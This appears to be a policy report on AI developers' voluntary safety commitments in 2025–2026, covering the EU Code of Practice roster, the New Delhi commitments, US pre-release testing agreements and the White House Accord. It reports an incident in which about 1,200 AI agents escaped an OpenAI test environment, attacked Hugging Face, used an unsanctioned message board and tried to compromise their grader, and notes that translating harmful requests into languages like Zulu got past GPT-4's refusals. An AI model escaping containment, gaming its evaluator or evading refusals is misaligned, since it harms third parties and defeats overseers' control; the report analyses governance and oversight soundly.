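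The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Meta had earlier undertaken, according to METR's December 2025 excerpts, to "stop development" of any model that reached its critical threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. At least one of the institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost".

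By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. These proposals differ from the Seoul text, under which each company is supposed to stop on its own. As the institute describes them, the proposals would require several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify.

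### Disputes over whether a framework applied

A company can also leave its framework unchanged but decide that it doesn't apply. Gallagher describes two such cases from February 2026, both involving original Seoul signatories.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way of measuring that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity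 in the relevant passage.

Google's case concerned whether an updated model needed new risk evaluations. Its framework calls for them when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said Google had carried out further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, in which case the public had been using it for seven days before Google published its evaluation.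 Google hasn't confirmed that, but the increase in the score was large enough to call for new evaluations under its framework whichever model Deep Think used.

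## The EU Code of Practice and the New Delhi commitments, 2025 to 2026

Under the Seoul commitments, nobody outside OpenAI or Google could settle whether their safety frameworks applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think. In the European Union, a regulator has some power over such questions. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union, wherever its headquarters are. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published three weeks earlier, describes one way of meeting those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 contributors, including companies, academics and campaigners, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

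### The three chapters

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form on which a developer documents its model, and the copyright chapter covers the policy a developer needs to comply with EU copyright law. Both are meant for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with "systemic risk", whom the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

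The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. With the usual approximation of six times parameters times tokens, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes out well above the line:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

A model with 30 billion parameters and the same data would need about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. Unlike the Seoul definition, the threshold doesn't rise as frontier models advance, so the safety chapter can still apply to a developer that falls behind the leaders.

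Much of the safety chapter follows the Seoul procedure, but a developer must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also provides for restricting or recalling a model already on the market, which the Seoul text barely mentions.

The larger difference is that developers must send their frameworks, and a report on each model before its release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell the Office about serious incidents, within days in the worst cases. They still choose their own risk thresholds, but now they have to justify them to officials who can ask questions. The public may see less, because the chapter requires published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

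Mistral seems never to have published the framework it promised at Seoul. Its largest models probably exceed the EU threshold, so the AI Office may hold a Mistral framework that outsiders haven't read.

### What a signature changes

Signing the Code doesn't create the underlying duties, and refusing to sign doesn't remove them. It changes how a company proves that it complies.

If two developers each offer a model above the threshold in Europe and only one signs the Code, the AI Office checks the signatory mainly against the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the other developer has to report its own measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the Office knows less about what the developer is doing. Signing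 therefore mostly saves a company trouble and doesn't conclusively prove that it complies with the Act.

The Code's rules for joining and leaving are also clearer than those of the Washington and Seoul commitments. Someone with the authority to bind the company signs a form. Companies can leave out chapters, but they lose the benefit of the Code for those subjects. They may withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the Commission will invite them to sign the new version, so the list of signatories could shrink without any company announcing its departure.

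Potential future providers can sign the code as well as existing ones, so a signatory doesn't need to have a model. The Commission lists only the signatories that agree to appear, so the public list may be incomplete.

### Who signed, and who disappeared

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 26 full signatories on 4 August 2025, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. As of 9 September 2026, the latest copy listed 21 full signatories, again plus xAI.

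| Position on the roster | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed in August 2025 and September 2026 | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
| Added after August 2025 | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| Listed in August 2025, since removed | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |
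| Safety and Security chapter only, throughout | xAI |

The list of signatories grew before it shrank. An intermediate copy of the European Commission's page has 28 full signatories, including Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. It also has "re-inventa" where Re-AuditIA used to be, which the table treats as a change of name. Neither name is on the latest list, so if they are different companies, one more company joined and one more left than the table shows.

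The eight removals probably happened between January and July 2026. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) still counted 29 signatories on 3 February, which matches the 28 names plus xAI. All eight were gone from the European Commission's page by 1 August.

None of the eight exits has been publicly explained. Some of the companies may have realised that they only built products on other developers' models, and so had no duties that the Code would help them meet. Others may have closed, or asked the Commission to stop displaying their names. These are formal exits, which neither the White House nor the Seoul roster has had. But none of the eight companies is known for training large general-purpose models, so it would be a mistake to count them as frontier developers that left.

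Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stability AI researchers, is also on the list, though Stability AI is not. Under the Commission's guidelines, a large image generator can count as a general-purpose model, so Black Forest Labs has duties in Europe although it never joined the White House or Seoul commitments.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the AI Act required. He argued that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European businesses that wanted to build on them. He also pointed out that more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to delay the rules. Kroet (2025) reported Meta's claim that the Code restricts innovation, and noted that companies that signed it still had to comply with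 the Act.

The Commission replied that a company outside the Code would have to show compliance in another way and might face closer scrutiny. This answers part of Meta's complaint, because if the Code asks for more than the Act does, Meta can do what the Act requires and defend that. But the Commission also expects non-signatories to explain how they comply, and suggests they do so by comparing their measures with the Code, so Meta may still be judged against it.

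Google shared some of Meta's concerns but signed anyway. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that parts of the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, citing copyright, delays to approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. A company could still prefer signing a Code it considered flawed to proving compliance without it.

In 2026 Meta did sign a different European code, on marking AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had joined it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. A headline that Meta has "signed the EU code" could refer only to this code, not the one Meta refused.

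Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice does not count as an exit, because Meta had never signed it. Meta is the only large American developer to have refused the Code publicly. It remains a signatory of the White House and Seoul commitments, neither of which was backed by a regulator.

### xAI's partial signature, and Aleph Alpha's

xAI took the opposite line on safety. At the end of July 2025 it announced that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter alone, and complained that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It now has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

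In a count of safety commitments, xAI's signature is equivalent to OpenAI's, because the chapters xAI did not sign mostly cover copyright and documentation for regulators and customers. xAI signed about three weeks before it finished its own overdue safety framework, which is a little surprising. The European duties may have prompted it to finish.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the German developer would endorse the transparency and copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk. The company had moved away from frontier models towards business services, including fine-tuning other developers' models. In *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha presented its signature as support for transparency and for obligations in proportion to a company's role, and said it had helped shape the code.

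The Commission lists Aleph Alpha without qualification, and only xAI's entry carries a note. Omitting a note for Aleph Alpha is reasonable if it has no model to which the safety chapter applies, but it means that a plain entry doesn't prove a company accepted all three chapters. The list could be misread as 21 complete safety pledges and one partial one, which is roughly the reverse of the truth for Aleph Alpha and xAI.

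### The frontier developers on the list

Seven of the 22 companies can reasonably be called frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. A stricter definition could include only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Mistral train their own large general-purpose models but have usually been some way behind, and Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models until recently.

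Counting Cohere and IBM would bring the total to nine. Both still train language models for businesses, but most of these are much smaller than the leading models, and it's doubtful whether either company has crossed the EU's compute threshold.

The other 13 include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company; ServiceNow, which sells business software; and Pleias, a French start-up that trains small models on openly licensed text. Several of the 13 have trained models from scratch. Their signatures may well matter for copyright or documentation, but they add little to a record of who has promised to control the most dangerous systems. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and losing eight small companies mattered much less than losing Google would.

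### Comparison with the Seoul roster

Of the Code's 22 signatories, only those nine companies, the seven plus Cohere and IBM, are also on the Seoul roster of 20.

| Home of the Seoul signatory | On the EU roster | Not on the EU roster |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (safety chapter) | Inflection, Magic, Meta, Nvidia |
| Europe | Mistral | None |
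| Canada | Cohere | None |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | None | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | None | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |

No Seoul signatory from Asia or the Gulf has signed the Code, probably because it is useful only to companies that offer models in the EU. A developer with few European customers, such as Naver, has little to gain from signing, whereas joining the Seoul commitments required only a promise and brought some prestige.

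This explanation works less well for Zhipu, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, whose models Europeans can download. The Act has lighter documentation rules for open models, but not for those with systemic risk. These developers may believe that their models fall below the threshold, or that the EU would struggle to enforce the rules against them. They may also have signed without agreeing to be listed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never joined at Seoul, aren't on this list either.

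Among the American companies, Inflection and Magic are absent, which is consistent with what happened to them after they joined the earlier commitments. Nvidia would have been an ordinary candidate because it trains and releases its own models. Unlike Meta, it doesn't seem to have explained its absence.

### After the enforcement powers began

The Act's duties for model developers were already law before 2 August 2026, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google or Meta, 3% of turnover is several billion euros. Developers have an extra year to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

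The new powers haven't visibly changed any company's position. The European Commission's lists of signatories from 1 August and 9 September have the same names. Meta is on neither, and xAI has still signed only one chapter. But the lists are only five weeks apart, and companies had known the date for two years, so any that the threat of fines would persuade could have signed earlier. The fines also apply to breaches of the Act whether or not a company has signed the code, so they are more a reason to comply with the Act than to sign.

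Enforcement might affect how signatories comply more than which companies sign. In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to encourage consistent use of the Code. When the Code was new, the Commission promised to treat companies that hadn't yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. That allowance gets harder to defend as time passes. While a company that misses its Seoul deadline risks a bad grade from a campaign group, a signatory that fails to meet a duty under the Code's safety chapter now risks an investigation.

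### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

The next summit after Paris took place in New Delhi in February 2026. On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) described them as bringing together leading frontier companies and Indian developers. Their contents are quite different from those of the Seoul commitments, despite the similar name.

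There are two promises, whose titles appear in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026):

1. **Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage.** Companies publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use their systems, so that governments can make better policy on jobs, skills and productivity.
2. **Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations.** Companies work with governments on datasets, tests and expertise to find out how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. They remain free to choose their own tools and methods.

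The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) adds that the usage figures are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Companies would report their progress through existing channels such as the framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The first promise is easy to check by seeing whether each company has published figures by the summit.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen signatories to the New Delhi commitments, but the fullest list, from The Asia Group, has only eleven distinct names: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. No official list of all thirteen seems to be available, so the other two are unknown. Digital Watch's session record, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, is of limited help because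 it misspells three of the Indian names as "Bharat Jain, Jani, and Socket".

None of the four Indian developers had been on the White House, Seoul or EU rosters. Sarvam AI used the summit to launch a 105-billion-parameter model designed for 22 Indian languages, and Gnani AI launched a speech recognition model. The seven foreign companies had all joined at Seoul. Meta signed in New Delhi seven months after it refused the EU Code, which is understandable because the New Delhi commitments cover statistics and language tests, and no regulator enforces them.

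Neither New Delhi promise concerns severe risks. Companies don't promise to test for dangerous capabilities, set a threshold, protect model weights or hold back a model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of it reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was more positive. He thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

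The governments' own declaration had moved in the same direction. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's, which refers to secure and trusted AI. One of the summit's working groups proposed a shared store of safety tests for developing countries, but this was not a company commitment.

This report doesn't count the New Delhi list as a safety roster, so a company's absence from it isn't a departure. Nolan's article introduces the two promises as safety commitments, but that label doesn't fit what companies agreed to do. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, regard the language promise as a real achievement, clear though nonbinding. But a company could keep it by measuring how accurately its chatbot answers farming questions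 in Marathi, without ever testing the safeguards. There is still a case for treating the promise as a safety measure, because tests in more languages could catch failures that English tests miss. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 was much more likely to answer harmful requests after they had translated them into languages such as Zulu.

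## The US testing agreements and the White House Accord, 2024 to 2026

The United States government has also made agreements with individual developers that let it test their models before public release. It makes these agreements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By May 2026, CAISI had announced agreements with five companies. That September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on auditors and company boards instead of government testers. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have both made agreements with CAISI and signed the accord.

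### Testing models before release

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson describing the older agreements as "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding.

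NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes how the testing works. Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This gives a better idea of the worst case, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help someone who gets around its refusals. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use secret information about weapons or computer networks. CAISI can also examine models after their release.

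By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. That is firmer evidence of access than the promises developers made at Bletchley, most of which were reportedly still unkept months later. But NIST didn't break down the total by company. The total may include released models from developers with no agreement, since CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

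The agreements don't appear to give CAISI a veto over releases. NIST lists their purposes as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do. If testers found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer would decide how to respond. The Seoul promise to stop in such a case depends on the developer's own tests. Google, for example, now has an outside tester and has promised to act on bad results, but that promise isn't known to cover the outside tester's findings.

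Axios called the May announcement a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. CAISI had changed a good deal at the start of Trump's term, and observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Chris Fall had just become its director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job. The testing continued through these changes, which suggests that both officials and companies found it useful.

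Amazon and Meta, two of the seven companies that joined the White House commitments in July 2023, weren't part of the announcement.

### The deleted announcement

On 11 May, six days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's page about the three new agreements was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page". The link later redirected to CAISI's website.

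*Commerce Department Quietly Removes Microsoft, Google, xAI Security Test Details*, a summary of the Reuters report, says only that the reason for the removal wasn't immediately clear. The administration was considering an executive order on new AI models at the time, so officials may have wanted to avoid getting ahead of it. The removal may equally have been routine website maintenance.

Neither CAISI nor any of the companies is known to have withdrawn from an agreement, so the deletion does not count as a formal exit. The redirect to CAISI's site also makes a cancellation less likely, as does the order about three weeks later that encouraged the same kind of testing. But the episode shows how easily a public record of commitments can be lost. Anyone who wanted to know what the Commerce Department had announced on 5 May soon had to rely on saved copies and press reports. The British government,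 by contrast, logs changes to its Seoul page.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump issued the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 1 or 2 June 2026. It asks companies to let the government preview powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The review is voluntary and can last up to 30 days. Rival developers release models within weeks of each other, so companies' willingness to accept the full 30 days would be a fair test of how much they value the review.

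The order came while the federal government was still working out its approach to AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a bipartisan bill called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own proposal the day after the order. One part, which it called "reverse federalism", would write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law. OpenAI was therefore asking for some binding rules while the White House was designing a voluntary review.

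On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework for evaluating new models and would discuss it with industry partners the next day. The official gave no details of its contents.

It is unclear which companies have agreed to take part in the framework. The five with CAISI agreements are the obvious candidates, but they made those agreements by May, before the framework was finished in August, and attending the August meeting doesn't amount to consent either. Meta's position is especially uncertain because, unlike the others, it was not in CAISI's announcement, so there is no existing arrangement for testing before release from which to infer that it joined. It is also unclear how the framework relates to CAISI's agreements. It may extend them to more developers or only set a timetable for the existing tests.

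### How the Accord came about

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the Accord and circulated the draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before a lunch with Trump at the White House on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

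Semafor based its story on one source and confirmed it with two others, while Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting. All the sources were anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the two accounts agree on the main points. Two of Politico's sources also said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, so Zuckerberg was probably its main author but not its only one.

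Zuckerberg and Huang had reportedly opposed an earlier White House plan for a joint public and private regulator. The Accord gave the industry a common text but did not create a regulator. This fits Meta's record of signing voluntary commitments but refusing the EU Code. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start, not the only thing the industry would ever do.

Despite its title, the Accord applies to the frontier models that companies already train and sell. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that on the day of the lunch, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

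### The four layers of control

The Accord fits on one page and calls for four layers of control, which are set out in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways.
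2. **An internal checking team.** This team finds out whether the controls and monitoring work, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the safeguards are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the whole process and receive reports from the internal and external reviewers.

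The words about hacking follow an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

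If the Accord had been in force and worked as intended, OpenAI's controls would have kept the agents inside the test environment, or at least alerted staff when they got out. The checking team would already have tested those alarms. An outside auditor might have found a weakness that OpenAI had missed, and the board committee would have made sure the company dealt with it. This would be better than relying on the engineers who run the test. But everyone involved works for the company or was hired by it, and the published accounts of the Accord mention no duty to tell the government, the public or a victim such as Hugging Face.

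The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee on the board. But American financial auditors work to detailed standards, and a regulator inspects the firms that audit listed companies. So far the Accord has only the companies' promise to meet regularly and develop standards. It leaves out the independent standards board and the federal regulator in Gallagher's similar proposal.

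The value of the fourth layer will vary by company. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, so it may need to change little. At Meta, a committee of independent directors could criticise Zuckerberg's decisions, but he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could vote them off the board.

### No penalties and no timetable

The Accord isn't legally enforceable and, as Stan points out, has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", which greatly overstates it, because a constitution gives somebody the power to enforce its rules.

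The Accord's lack of deadlines may matter more than its lack of penalties. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, but their deadline made missing frameworks easy to spot. A company that has not appointed an auditor under the Accord can say it is still looking for one. Without a deadline, a lapse is hard to identify until a company openly refuses to meet a commitment.

Regulators could in principle treat a broken promise as deception, as Kelley Drye argued about the 2023 commitments. The Accord states that its steps will give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, which makes it easier to argue that the promise was addressed to consumers. A company that announced an independent audit and never held one would face some risk of enforcement, but regulators would find it much harder to pursue a company for a superficial audit because the Accord sets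 no minimum standard.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times. He didn't name possible members or explain how the committee would work.

### Who signed and who didn't

Trump and six executives signed the Accord. The table covers their six companies, the other companies from the July 2023 roster, and those with CAISI agreements.

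| Company | White House commitments of 2023 | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July | No | Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign |
| Anthropic | July | August 2024 | Signed by Dario Amodei |
| Google | July | May 2026 | Signed by Sundar Pichai |
| Inflection | July | No | Not a signatory |
| Meta | July | No | Signed by Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | July | May 2026 | Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign |
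| Nvidia | September | No | Signed by Jensen Huang |
| OpenAI | July | August 2024 | Signed by Greg Brockman |
| xAI | Never joined | May 2026 | Signed by Elon Musk |

xAI now often appears in the news under the name SpaceXAI.

Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that didn't sign. Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Bezos, who founded Amazon, were at the lunch where the other executives agreed to the text. There is no documented explanation for why either company didn't sign. Other guests who didn't sign included Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and two executives from Palantir, which had joined the White House commitments in September 2023.

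Microsoft and Amazon remain on the 2023, Seoul and EU lists, and Microsoft also lets CAISI test its models. Meta signed the Accord but had no announced agreement with CAISI as of May. Signing the Accord doesn't by itself show that Meta accepts more outside scrutiny than Microsoft does.

### Comparison with the 2023 text

The table compares the July 2023 commitments with the Accord as IANS and Hindustan Times reported it.

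| Subject | July 2023 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming for every major release, with help from independent experts | Monitoring during training and deployment, with an external check on the safeguards |
| Oversight inside the company | No equivalent | A checking team and a board committee |
| Cooperation | Sharing information about dangerous capabilities with companies and governments | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
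| Public reports | One for each significant release | None mentioned |
| Protection of model weights | Required for unreleased models in scope | Not mentioned separately |
| Rewards for finding flaws, labels on AI-generated media, research on discrimination and privacy | Included | None mentioned |
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the "current industry frontier" | Frontier models, with no reported definition |
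| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No end date reported |

The Accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 text but does more to check that companies keep their word. An internal team, an outside auditor and some of the directors would each examine the safeguards. But their findings go to the board, whereas under the 2023 text companies promised a public report on each important model. Outside researchers depend on such reports to assess whether companies have kept their commitments.

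Neither text sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. If an auditor under the Accord concluded that a model's safeguards had failed, the board committee would have to make sure the problem was dealt with, but the company could keep selling the model in the meantime. The Seoul commitments are stricter on this point, at least on paper.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord doesn't end when regulation takes effect. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies commit to the steps whether or not a law requires them. Because the Accord is voluntary, it doesn't count as regulation that would end the 2023 commitments, which probably still apply to all the Accord's signatories except xAI.

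The Accord is also weaker than the proposal in Amodei's essay of 12 September. According to Holland & Knight, his first step was to place independent evaluators inside frontier companies, with ongoing access, much like an employee's, to internal systems, training and safety practices. The Accord's external auditor could have such access, but the reported text doesn't require it, so a company could meet the third layer with an annual visit.

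### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Amodei's essay also led to a lawsuit before the Accord existed. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

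The plaintiffs argue that customers pay a monthly fee partly for steadily better models, so an agreement among competitors to improve their models more slowly gives subscribers less for the same money, much as an agreement to raise prices would. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day of the essay. They also cite a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and called on the government to support a global effort.

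Public agreement with an essay is fairly weak evidence of a deal, because the executives could have shared an opinion without promising each other anything. The July statement could even help the companies, since people with a secret agreement don't usually ask the government to arrange one. But Amodei saw the danger himself, and wrote in the essay that it would help if the government mediated discussions between laboratories, "or at least" enabled them.

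Holland & Knight also considers agreements on pace risky. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, a court could treat them as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of some joint research and standards work, offers only partial protection. The firm therefore thinks government involvement is important, and that new legislation may be too.

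The Accord seems much safer from an antitrust challenge. It makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and the reported text contains no agreement about the speed of development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI regulation.

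The promise of regular meetings is the accord's weak point under antitrust law. Competing companies can usually discuss how to test for biological risks without much trouble, but discussing when each plans to release its next model would be riskier. Trump's signature wouldn't necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials did not give oil companies immunity from antitrust law.

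The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the merits of the slowdown case. In late October, SpaceXAI was still trying to separate itself from the other defendants and take the dispute to arbitration, and the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

### A suit to stop new models

On 12 November, four non-profit groups with nearly the opposite complaint sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

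The groups' case relies on California's unfair competition law, not antitrust law. The unfair competition law covers a wide range of unlawful and unfair business conduct. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, including their computers, and they cite reported cyberattacks involving AI.

All five defendants had signed the Accord six weeks earlier, and Nvidia is the only signatory that the groups didn't sue. The companies could cite the Accord as evidence that they are improving their safeguards, while the groups could reply that companies with adequate safeguards wouldn't have needed to promise them. The order the groups want would go much further than any promise on the rosters, because it would apply to new models regardless of test results.

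### New signatories, meetings and withdrawals

By 4 December 2026, only two months after the Accord, no new signatory, withdrawal or meeting appears to have been publicly reported. The companies set no date for their first meeting, so they haven't broken their promise to meet. They could also have met privately, particularly with an antitrust suit pending against four of the six.

Changes in the Accord's membership may be hard to follow because its roster consists of the signatures on the document the White House released. There is no known procedure for adding a company, and a company that lost interest could simply stop attending meetings. The EU updates its list regularly, so it at least shows when a company has left.

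### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang, one of the six people who signed the Accord, had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, would run the company temporarily. The board unanimously reinstated him eleven days later. In announcing his return, Nvidia referred to recent reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board had received advice from senior levels of the US government and was confident that he posed no national security risk, but its investigation continues.

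The wording of the Accord suggests that a company remains a signatory after the person who signed for it leaves, as Huang did when he resigned from Nvidia. The executives wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so they were making promises for their companies. OpenAI's signature also supports this reading, since it came from Brockman, the company's president, rather than Altman, its chief executive. Nvidia therefore remained a signatory during the eleven days when Kress was in charge, and its status didn't depend on Huang's return.

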